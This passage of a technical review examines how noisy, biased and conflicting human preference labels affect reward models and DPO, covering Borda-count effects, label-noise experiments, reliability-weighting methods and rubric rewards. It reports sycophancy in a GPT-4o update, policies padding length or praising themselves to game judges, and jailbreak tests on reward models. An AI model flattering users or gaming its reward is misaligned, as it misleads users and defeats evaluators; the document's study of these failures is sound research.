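| Same verdict when asked twice | 58% | 100% |
| How often an ideally fitted reward model matches the judge's labels | 70% | 100% |
| How often that reward model picks the better output | 100% | 70% |

With enough labels from the first judge, a reward model can learn to pick the better output every time, because the better output wins 70% of comparisons of every kind. A reward model trained on the second judge's labels learns only to measure length. Yet the second judge does better on the usual checks, because it never contradicts itself and its labels are easy to predict. To detect the problem, a developer needs labels from someone who doesn't share the bias.

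The 70% in the last row also depends on longer outputs usually being better. Once the policy learns that length raises the score, it can pad its outputs, and length will no longer indicate quality.

Real judges are more likely to give length some weight than to judge by length alone. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley-Terry model but adds 0.5 to an output's score for every 100 words. The 356-word necklace answer gets about 1.5 points more for length than the 53-word one, so the short answer must be better by about 1.5 points in other respects to be chosen half the time. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of this bonus more precise but doesn't make the bonus smaller.

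### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context includes the annotator's identity, the criterion they applied and passing influences on their judgement.

One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose the information lowers satisfaction by one point for 80% of users and raises it by ten points for the other 20%. Including it would raise average satisfaction by 1.2 points, but 80% of comparisons would be labeled in favor of the answer without it, and that answer would score 1.39 higher.

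More data can't solve this, because choices don't show how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it is impossible, in general, to tell from comparisons which output has the higher average value. Suppose everyone values output A at 0. In one population, half value B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so their labels look the same.

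*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives a more hopeful example, in which a model recovers the preferences of two groups from labels that don't identify who gave them. This requires the right assumption about how the groups choose, which a developer would normally have to get from another source.

With three or more outputs, the scores can also contradict the majority. In an election by Borda count, a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks a rival lower. Similarly, an output's Borda count here is the average share of labels it wins against the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with these shares:

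| Output | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 90% | 65% |
| C | 40% | 10% | – | 25% |

A wins a majority against both B and C, and in their example it also has the highest average value. But B has the highest Borda count, because it beats C by so much. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B about 0.15 above A, which predicts that 54% of people prefer B to A, although 60% actually prefer A.

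This follows from the conditions for the lowest loss. If r_a is the score of output a and p(a, c) is the share of labels that prefer a to c, then for every output a

Σ_c σ(r_a − r_c) = Σ_c p(a, c)

Each output's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins. Raising an output's score raises its predicted wins against every other output, so the output with more wins gets the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any output any score. The classifier that Sun and colleagues propose also scores outputs with more wins higher, since an output's chance of being chosen is its average share of wins.

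The Borda order is correct if the whole population fits a Bradley-Terry model. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that it usually matches the order of average value when hidden context adds the same kind of variation to every output. It can be wrong when some outputs divide people more than others, as information about the Pell Grant does.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO also ranks outputs by Borda count, and that the ranking depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. In the table above, suppose C makes up a share q of the sampled outputs and A and B split the rest equally. A's Borda count exceeds B's by 0.1 − 0.4q, so A comes first if C makes up less than a quarter of the outputs, and B comes first if C makes up more. A developer can therefore change the winner by sampling more bad outputs, even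 if nobody's preferences change.

Shirali and colleagues also argue that DPO favours mediocre compromises. In their example, one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium ones. Short and long summaries have the highest average value, but DPO ranks medium first. With the values they give, however, medium summaries win only 50.3% of comparisons, a score gap of about 0.01, so training with any ordinary penalty would barely change the policy.

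Annotators may also have a reason to lie. Supporters of A who prefer B to C could help A by falsely marking C above B. If slightly more than a tenth of all annotators did this, B's average would fall below 60% and A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for hidden context in Anthropic's preference data, where some annotators chose the more helpful output and others the more harmless one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. On helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness model was no better than chance, with an accuracy of 49.5%, while the combined model reached 68.2%.

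They also trained models that predict a distribution of values for each output, one of them with the earlier mean-and-variance method that Zhang and colleagues used as a comparison. When the researchers ranked outputs by the average of each distribution, these models preferred the harmful answer 30.5% and 32.1% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary combined model did. When they ranked outputs by a pessimistic estimate near the bottom of each distribution, the rates fell to 20.3% and 13.4%, with little or no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Ranking this way made the models more cautious when the two criteria conflicted, but the researchers didn't train a policy with them.

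Collecting more information about annotators can help. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a common extension of the Bradley-Terry model that gives each annotator a reliability, which multiplies the gap between the two outputs' scores. This accounts for carelessness, but it still assumes that careful annotators would all rank the outputs in the same order. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each label with another from the same person allows an approximate correction to DPO. Labels from every type of user on every pair would allow an exact correction, but it could use only the pairs on which all types agree.

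Both groups of researchers compare the Borda count with average value, which is not a neutral standard because it treats one person's ten points as equal to another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The statistical review leaves open whether developers should aim for an average, a separate result for each group or person, or something that works acceptably for everyone.

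### Cycles

In the job-loss example, the explanation beat the sympathy, the sympathy beat the list and the list beat the explanation, each by two to one. All three outputs therefore have a Borda count of one half.

The best fit therefore gives all three outputs the same score. The reward model then predicts an even split on every pair, although the real split is always two to one. It would also give equal scores to three outputs that nobody could tell apart. The average loss is 0.693 per label, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicted the true shares.

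The result is worse if the dataset leaves out one of the comparisons. Suppose annotators never compare the list with the explanation. The other two comparisons each produce a reward gap of log 2, or 0.69, so the explanation ends up 1.39 above the list. The reward model then predicts that 80% of people prefer the explanation to the list, even though two thirds actually prefer the list.

### Models without a single score

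*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two outputs together and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. The preference model can represent the two-to-one cycle exactly. With enough data, its predictions also don't depend on how often each output appears in the dataset.

A policy can't simply maximise this probability, because the answer depends on what the other output is. Munos and colleagues treat training as a game between two policies, each trying to write outputs that beat the other's:

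π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π preferred to π′)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its policy. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) notes that the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy. In the table with A, B and C, this policy always writes A, which beats the other two. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same approach to diffusion models, which are often used to generate images.

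In a cycle, the equilibrium policy mixes its outputs. Suppose that 36% of annotators in the job-loss example read "helpful" as informative, and 32% hold each of the other two readings. The explanation then has a slightly higher Borda count than the other two responses, so a policy that maximises the score would always explain. The equilibrium policy would explain 36% of the time, sympathise 28% and give the list 36%. If the supportive reading had the 36% share instead, and the other two had 32% each, the score-maximising policy would always sympathise, while the equilibrium shares would shift by at most eight points.

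Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the Nash solution reflects diverse preferences better. The contrast is weaker when training includes the usual penalty, because the score gaps here are only about 0.05. So if β is 0.1 and the starting policy gives the three outputs equally often, ordinary RLHF would produce a policy that explains 52% of the time, sympathises 30% and gives the list 18%.

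To find the equilibrium, they developed an algorithm called Nash-MD. At each step, the policy and an opponent each generate an output, and the preference model's comparison of the two determines the reward. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting one, so the developer doesn't have to store every past version. They prove that the policy approaches the equilibrium of a game with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, but the proof assumes the algorithm can adjust the probability of every possible output separately.

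"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" tested several versions of Nash-MD on summarisation, with another language model as the judge. The best version won 59.8% of comparisons against the RLHF baseline, and the worst won 28.4%. According to the paper, the experiment was not meant to show that either approach is superior, partly because the two used different learned models.

Comparing outputs in pairs instead of giving each a single score takes more computation for some tasks. To choose the best of 64 outputs, a reward model computes 64 scores, while a full set of comparisons requires 2,016 verdicts. Training has to generate an opponent's output as well as the policy's own. A preference model can also have position bias, because it takes two outputs in a particular order, whereas the theory assumes that swapping them gives exactly the opposite verdict.

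The Nash approach still pools everyone's labels and ignores how strongly people feel. In the college example, 80% of users prefer an answer that omits the Pell Grant information, so without a penalty the equilibrium policy would always leave it out.

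## Training experiments with noisy labels

In theory, random mistakes slow learning but don't change which outputs the policy comes to prefer, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Testing this requires knowing which labels are wrong, and human preference data doesn't include that information. Gao and colleagues therefore treated a large reward model's labels as correct.

### Adding noise on purpose

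The researchers trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human preference pairs. For each prompt, they sampled eight outputs from a language model with 770 million parameters and paired them at random. The reward model labelled the pairs. The researchers then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels and trained the language model on the labelled pairs with DPO. They used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and helpful dialogue.

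The researchers corrupted the labels in three ways. Random noise flips every label with the same probability. Stochastic noise divides the gap between the two outputs' scores by a constant and draws the label from the Bradley-Terry formula, so pairs with close scores flip most often. Gaussian noise adds a separate random error to each output's score before the comparison, similar to the errors of an inaccurate reward model.

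The win rate is how often the large reward model scored the trained policy's output above the starting model's. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Policies trained with 45% noise still won more than half the time. At 50% noise, where the labels carry no information, the win rate fell below half, which means training made the policy worse than the starting model.

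The shape of this curve fits the earlier calculation of how many extra labels are needed to offset noise. A dataset of fixed size can have more than enough labels at a 20% flip rate but far too few at 45%, where a near-even pair needs 100 times as many as it would without flips.

The paper's abstract gives only the steepest figure, a loss of 30 points of win rate for ten points of noise, and later work tends to repeat it. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, cite drops of "tens of percentage points" just after estimating that 20% to 40% of labels in modern datasets may be wrong. That whole range lies below the level at which Gao and colleagues measured such drops. (The published noise rates also count some honest disagreement as error.)

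The three kinds of noise did about the same harm at equal noise rates. This is a little surprising, because Brocai and Becker's argument about rankings suggests that errors on close pairs should matter less than random flips, which also affect pairs with a clear winner. Their argument may not apply to training, or five to ten repeated runs may have been too few to detect a difference.

The same reward model labelled the pairs and graded the policy, so the win rate measures how well the policy learned that model's preferences. People might have liked the results less. The policy was also tiny by current standards.

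*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also varied label noise, using a modified form of DPO. The win rates of the trained policies fell as noise rose. For one version of the method, however, accuracy at picking the better output in held-out pairs rose slightly, so a developer who checked only this accuracy would have missed the decline in the quality of the model's own outputs.

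### Why a biased judge may do more harm

None of the three kinds of simulated noise favours any feature of the text, such as its length, so the errors cancel over many pairs. A judge that always picks the longer output, like the one in the earlier example, makes errors that all favour length and therefore don't cancel. The win rates at 30% noise may therefore be higher than a model would reach if trained on labels from a biased judge that is wrong on 30% of pairs. Gao and colleagues tested only one kind of noise at a time and left mixtures to future work.

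Even a small bias can have a large effect on the policy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers biases caused by annotators' condition while they work, which can push many of them the same way on the same kind of prompt. In its example, the bias raises the chance of preferring one output from 50% to 53%, which is a score gap of 0.12 under the Bradley-Terry formula. If β, the weight of the penalty in RLHF, is 0.1, a policy that started out writing the two outputs equally often will end up writing the favoured one 77% of the time.

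Real AI judges seem to err in patterns. *DeDPO* (2026), a paper on image generators, used an AI judge that agreed with human labels 80% of the time. The researchers examined the prompts where the two disagreed and found systematic differences in how the judge and people viewed the images. Flipping a random 20% of the human labels would have given the same rate of agreement without those patterns.

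*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that reward models trained on HelpSteer2 stayed accurate when the labels were shifted systematically, but became less accurate as more labels were replaced with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 72.2% with three quarters random and 53.2% with all of them random. This result may not hold for other systematic errors. The shift was a calibration error, meaning a consistent misuse of the scale, and an error that affects all outputs alike need not change their order, whereas a preference for length does. The study also did not train policies with the reward models.

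### Dropping doubtful pairs

Gao and colleagues first tried stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. Increasing the penalty for moving away from the starting model did not help in general, and increasing dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) made the results significantly worse.

Filtering out low-confidence pairs worked better. The researchers calculated each pair's confidence, σ(r_A − r_B), from the large reward model's scores and kept only pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half the data but improved the policy at every noise rate for stochastic and Gaussian noise. It did not help with random noise, because random flips are just as common among confident pairs as among doubtful ones. At 0.99, too little data remained and performance fell in every case.

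Developers can't expect quite the same benefit, because the confidence scores came from the same model that defined the correct labels. Filtering by annotators' own confidence helps less. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) removed the MultiPref pairs on which annotators had reported the least confidence, then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 36.1%, while its uncorrected rate fell from 39.5% to 38.7%.

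Filtering also removes disputed pairs. If the confidence matched the share of people who prefer the winning output, a threshold of 0.8 would drop every pair on which more than a fifth of people dissent, including the necklace pair, with its 75–25 split. The filter would discard the majority's votes on that pair along with the minority's, so it would not overrule the minority. But the policy would then have to answer such questions by generalising from the remaining pairs, on which at least 80% of people agree.

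*Clean First, Align Later* (2025) reviews 13 methods for cleaning preference data. They use AI judges, reward models or simpler rules to find unreliable data, then remove it or flip its labels. Flipping is harsher on people with a minority preference, because an honest vote for the long necklace answer is then counted as a vote for the short one instead of just being dropped.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

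If a developer knows how often labels flip, there is a way to keep all the data. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the training loss so that random flips cancel out on average. Write L(A, B) for the ordinary DPO loss when the label says A is better, and ε for the flip rate. The corrected loss for a label that favours A is

L_corrected = [(1 − ε) L(A, B) − ε L(B, A)] / (1 − 2ε)

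With the necklace scores from before, the loss is 0.29 for a label favouring the short answer and 1.39 for one favouring the long answer. At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected losses are −0.08 and 1.75. If the annotator truly preferred the short answer, the recorded label will be "short" 80% of the time and "long" 20% of the time. The average corrected loss is then 0.8 × (−0.08) + 0.2 × 1.75, or about 0.29, which is the loss the correct label would have given. At a flip rate of 50%, the labels contain no information about the true preference, and the formula divides by zero.

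Label smoothing, the older remedy, adds a share of the opposite label's loss, whereas this method subtracts it. Smoothing stops the model from becoming too sure of any label, but it doesn't undo the effect of flipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues report that their loss gave significantly higher win rates than both plain DPO and smoothing, including in a test with Llama-2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge.

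A developer rarely knows the flip rate, though. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that 5% to 20% covers most real data, but an agreement rate can't confirm this because differences in taste also lower agreement. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) presents a more recent method that also assumes a noise rate below one half.

Getting the rate wrong costs the minority most. If a share p of the labels favour A, the corrected loss is lowest when the model predicts

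(p − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose nobody makes a mistake on the necklace question and 25% of people really do prefer the long answer. A developer who assumes a 20% flip rate will train the model towards a prediction of 92% for the short answer and 8% for the long one, and the score gap will grow from 1.1 to 2.4. The formula treats genuine disagreement as error up to the assumed rate, so a minority of 20% or less disappears from the prediction, and the loss pushes the two scores apart without limit.

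### Estimating who is reliable

RE-PO, which Cao and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, estimates the reliability of labels during training. It assumes that each pair has one true preference and that annotator k reports it correctly with probability η_k. If the policy currently gives probability p to the annotator's choice, the probability that the label is correct is

w = pη_k / (pη_k + (1 − p)(1 − η_k))

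Training alternates between two steps. The program calculates w for each label, then updates the policy, counting the label as w votes for the annotator's choice and 1 − w votes for the other output. It also moves its estimate of each annotator's reliability towards the average w of their labels. This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for estimating unobserved quantities.

Suppose an annotator has a reliability of 0.9 and the policy gives the short necklace answer a 75% probability of being preferred. If the annotator picks the short answer, w is 0.96. If they pick the long one, w is 0.75, so three quarters of their vote counts for the long answer and one quarter for the short one. When w is below one half, training on the label moves the policy away from the annotator's choice.

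Cao and colleagues give two examples of labels with very low w, and both look like mistakes. In one, the prompt asked for the topic of a text as a single number. The output labelled as better gave the right number and then rambled through unrelated problems, while the rejected output added only a short explanation. RE-PO estimated the chance that this label was correct at about 4%.

They tested the method on two language models, with prompts from a public collection called UltraFeedback. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

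| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.1% | 29.7% |
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| DPO corrected for a known flip rate | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Hölder-DPO, which ignores extreme outliers | 30.1% | 39.3% |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

The loss corrected for flips did no better than plain DPO in these experiments, and clearly worse on Llama. This was a hard test for it because the labels' true flip rate was unknown, and Cao and colleagues had an interest in their own method, RE-PO, doing well. RE-PO beat the standard version of all four training algorithms on both models, but label smoothing beat RE-PO in two of the eight comparisons.

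The seven-point gain on Mistral depends heavily on the settings. It came with a starting reliability of 0.9. Starting values of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 gave win rates between 30.9% and 31.4%, a gain of less than three points. The result also depends on how quickly the reliability estimates change. These comparisons use the same benchmark as the main result, so some of the seven points may come from picking the best setting.

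These datasets don't identify annotators either, so RE-PO treated all the labels as the work of one person. The gains in the table must therefore come from trusting a label less when the policy disagrees with it, not from telling good annotators from bad ones. Only the test on MultiPref used real identities, for 227 annotators including domain experts. In that test, RE-PO raised the win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral, and the gains were similar with a different AI judge.

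The researchers also added known amounts of noise to labels, and the estimated reliabilities were close to the true ones. Their proof that RE-PO can recover the true reliabilities assumes that the policy's probabilities already match people's true preferences. They acknowledge that RE-PO could place high confidence in wrong labels if the starting model were badly misaligned.

The same mechanism works against people with unusual tastes. For example, an annotator might never make a mistake but like longer answers than most people do. If the policy consistently gives this annotator's choices a probability of 95% on half of the pairs and 25% on the other half, where length decides the choice, the estimated reliability settles at 0.72 and w for the unusual votes at 0.46. Because w is below 0.5, each of those votes for a longer answer counts slightly more for the shorter answer than for the longer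 one.

### Weighting pairs by reliable agreement

RGPO (Huang et al., ICML 2026) estimates reliability before training starts and without using the policy. For each annotator, it fits a table of nine probabilities, which give the chance of each vote (first output, tie or second output) for each possible true preference. The table can represent an annotator who calls a tie too often as well as one who is often wrong. RGPO then infers the most likely true preference for each pair and discards the pairs inferred to be ties.

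It also gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. With P as the reliability-weighted share of votes for one output, leaving out ties, the weight is

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

weight = ½ (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

where λ controls how sharply the weights differ. With λ at 1 and equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one split 0.59 and an even split 0.50. The weighting is thus quite mild, and an evenly split pair that survives the first step still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

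Tests that removed one part of the method at a time agree with this. With Llama-3-8B trained on MultiPref, Huang and colleagues found:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| DPO on majority labels | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| RGPO without the reliability estimate | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without the agreement weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
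| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain comes from inferring the labels and dropping the ties. Results for other combinations vary. On Qwen2.5-7B, RGPO lowered DPO's Arena-Hard score from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest gains came with SimPO, a method related to DPO that doesn't use the starting model, but some of these only partly reversed losses from bad training. On HelpSteer2, plain SimPO cut Llama's uncorrected win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%, and RGPO brought it back up to 25.6%.

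The HelpSteer2 results raise doubts about what "reliability" means here. The dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues grouped the votes by their place in each pair's list, treating all first votes as one person's, all second votes as another's, and so on. They found that the six groups had different scoring habits and argue that these differences are useful. But roughly 1,000 people produced the votes, so each group must contain votes from many people. If the method still helps, it probably doesn't depend on knowing which people are careful.

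RGPO discards 29% of pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2 as ties, whereas majority voting discards 12% in each. Huang and colleagues see this as the removal of ambiguous, noisy samples. Some of it surely is, but Zhang and colleagues traced much of the disagreement in both datasets to taste or unclear prompts. If two people strongly prefer the short answer and two strongly prefer the long one, RGPO can treat the pair as though nobody had a preference. It may also give an annotator with unusual tastes a low reliability score, which reduces the weight of their votes on factual pairs too.

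AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard can't show whether ignoring minority preferences matters. Both use an AI judge to compare the policy's outputs with a reference model's, so if the judge shares the majority's preferences, a policy that ignores every minority preference won't score lower for it.

### Asking a stronger judge

The methods so far work with the labels that a developer already has. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead consult a strong LLM judge when an output is unlike those the reward model was trained on. A prediction may be uncertain because people disagree, which more data would not change, or because the reward model was trained on too few similar pairs. They want to send only the second kind to the judge.

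One study trained a preference model, which compares two outputs at once, on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2. With each prediction, the model also calculates how far the pair lies from its training data. If this distance is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before answering, judges the pair instead.

On RewardBench, the preference model alone was right 87.3% of the time, and the judge, DeepSeek-R1, was right 92.3% of the time. Sending the most unfamiliar 42.5% of pairs to the judge gave 91.6% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for sending the same number at random. On RM-Bench, a harder test in which style often misleads reward models, sending 44% of pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%. Most of that gain came from mathematics and code, where there is a correct answer to find. Each improved by 24 points, while ordinary chat improved by six.

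The effect on a trained policy was much smaller. With no routing, the policy scored 28.1% on Arena-Hard. It scored 29.8% when the most unfamiliar 18% of pairs were routed during training, and 28.5% when a similar number were routed at random. With fewer pairs routed at random, it scored lower than with no routing, which suggests that differences of about a point are mostly chance.

In principle, this repair protects minority preferences best, because the preference model still handles familiar pairs that divide people, and it can predict an even split. But when the judge, DeepSeek-R1, decides a pair, Xu and colleagues record its choice as almost certain unless it calls a tie. Zhang and colleagues' AI judge usually named a winner even when annotators strongly disagreed. If DeepSeek-R1 does the same, the policy would be trained on one model's choices as if they were almost certain, even on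 unfamiliar questions of taste.

### Combining several judges

Using several judges reduces the influence of any one model's preferences. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten AI judges score outputs on separate qualities, such as truthfulness and clarity, and trained a small model to combine their scores into one. They measured success with R², the share of the variation in the target scores that a prediction explains.

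The best single judge reached 0.353, a plain average of all ten judges reached 0.498, and the learned combination reached 0.578. But more than half of the learned combination's improvement over the average came from correcting the scale, since fitting a straight line to a simple score gave 0.544. The learned combination was also more stable when the researchers distorted the judges' scales, for instance by making some judges too generous.

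The target scores came from a language model, not from people. The model played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and the researchers drew one character at random for each output. They did not train a policy on the combined scores. The study therefore shows that ten scores can predict simulated tastes fairly well, but not that combining them makes a better training signal.

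The results do show clearly how averaging can hide unusual preferences. When Sprejer and colleagues replaced the randomly drawn character with the average of all 14, R² rose to about 0.69, because averaging removes the disagreements between characters and makes the target easier to predict. When they fitted a separate combination to each character, R² was 0.69 for the student but only 0.44 for the child. Separate combinations at least take the child's preferences into account, while a developer who fitted only the average would see a better score without seeing whose preferences it represented poorly. The harmlessness judge also contributed very little to the predictions, so a developer who removed the least useful judges might remove one that matters for safety.

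### The GPT-4o update

Companies rarely publish how contradictory feedback affects their deployed models. The most detailed account concerns an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Unlike in pairwise comparisons, users rate one answer without seeing an alternative, and only those who click are counted. OpenAI considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but notes that it can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been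 limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the new version. A/B tests give a small number of users the new version and compare their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. Nobody specifically flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process did not test for it. OpenAI followed the users' feedback over the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

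OpenAI gives no figures and presents its explanation as an early assessment. The update included several changes at once, including to how the model used memory and fresher data, so the case can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

It resembles the biased judge more than the random one. If users tend to reward agreement, a model trained on more of their ratings will learn that tendency more reliably. Methods such as RE-PO and RGPO would probably not have helped, since they give more weight to people who agree with the prevailing preference. The expert testers were the outliers here, so a reliability estimate might well have given them lower scores.

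OpenAI's remedies rely more on judgement than on statistics. The company said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good, add tests for sycophancy, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also wants better checks of whether models follow its Model Spec, which describes how they should behave and already discouraged sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default could not capture every preference.

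## Trials of written criteria in place of an overall choice

With a rubric, the developer lists what a good answer to the prompt should contain, and a judge checks each output against the list. This removes the need for a pairwise label saying which output is better. Methods such as RE-PO and RGPO keep that label and try to correct it.

### From a rubric to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each criterion a weight and calculate

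r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not. An AI judge decides each c_j separately. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. The weights come from labels: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one, and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake.

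Gunjal and colleagues also tried a generic list of four criteria. An output should be accurate, give sufficient detail, be concise and meet the user's practical needs. Suppose both necklace answers are accurate and useful, but only the long one is detailed and only the short one is concise. With equal weights, both answers score 0.75. A developer could break this tie by calling detail important and concision optional, or the reverse:

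| Criterion | Short answer | Long answer | Weight if detail matters more | Weight if concision matters more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Detailed | No | Yes | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Concise | Yes | No | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Useful | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Short answer's score** | | | 0.77 | **0.90** |
| **Long answer's score** | | | **0.90** | 0.77 |

Two annotators could agree on every "yes" and "no" in this table and still choose different winners. The rubric is more informative than a vote alone because it shows that they disagree about the importance of detail and concision, not about accuracy. But someone still has to choose the weights, as with any conflict between written principles.

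The choice of weights can matter more in training than one would expect from a gap of 0.13. Most of these trials use GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several outputs for a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If half the sampled outputs resemble the short answer and half the long one, the winners get +1 and the losers −1, whatever the gap. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would then change the policy as much as 0.7 and 0.3. Real samples also differ in other ways, which weakens the effect. GRPO normalizes a reward model's scores in the same way.

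### Rubrics written for each prompt

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of scientific ones. For each prompt, language models read a reference answer and then wrote a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. One question, which leaves little room for taste, asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric requires the correct formula and a recommendation of about 150 mEq, and gives further credit for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first.

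In one trial, researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the most successful version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the output a single score from 1 to 10, without adding up weights. Compared with a judge that gave such a score without a rubric, this improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded against physicians' criteria, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both figures are relative improvements, not percentage points.

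Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums were more controllable than a single score from a judge, but brittle. With a single score, though, the developer can't inspect how the judge balances the criteria. For a question about a necklace, the judge's choice between detail and concision would again be hidden.

The generic list did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics. The researchers attribute this to generic criteria missing what a particular question requires. This is plausible, but the prompt-specific rubrics also contained facts from the reference answers, which may have helped the judge. For example, a judge that doesn't know the right dose can't reliably assess an answer's accuracy from a generic criterion, but it can if the rubric states the dose.

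A smaller experiment on HealthBench helps to separate the two effects. The scores are for policies trained with each kind of reward:

| Reward | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall score, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Judge's overall score, guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Rubrics added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. Reference answers alone added 7.8 points. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses scoring against a reference, but the two differ by only 0.3 points. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%, about the same as the best model-written ones.

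HealthBench may also favour training on rubrics, because it grades answers against checklists and because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the finished policies. This may partly explain the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond, where only the final choice counts.

Importance labels made little difference on HealthBench. A policy trained without them scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for one trained with them. A medical answer can often meet most of its criteria at once, and weighting them matters only when meeting one criterion means failing another.

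### Adding criteria during training

A rubric written in advance can miss what a policy later learns to do. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the rubric rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky, so an answer that adds irrelevant chemistry still gets full marks. The paper also cites earlier work in which policies learned to praise themselves. An answer might call its own advice "the most relevant", and the judge would then mark it as relevant.

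Their method adds criteria as training proceeds. For each prompt, a language model compares eight pairs of outputs, each with one output from the current policy and one from either the starting model or the policy's previous version. It turns the differences into about eight new criteria, which join those that people wrote. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts with about ten human-written criteria each:

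| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
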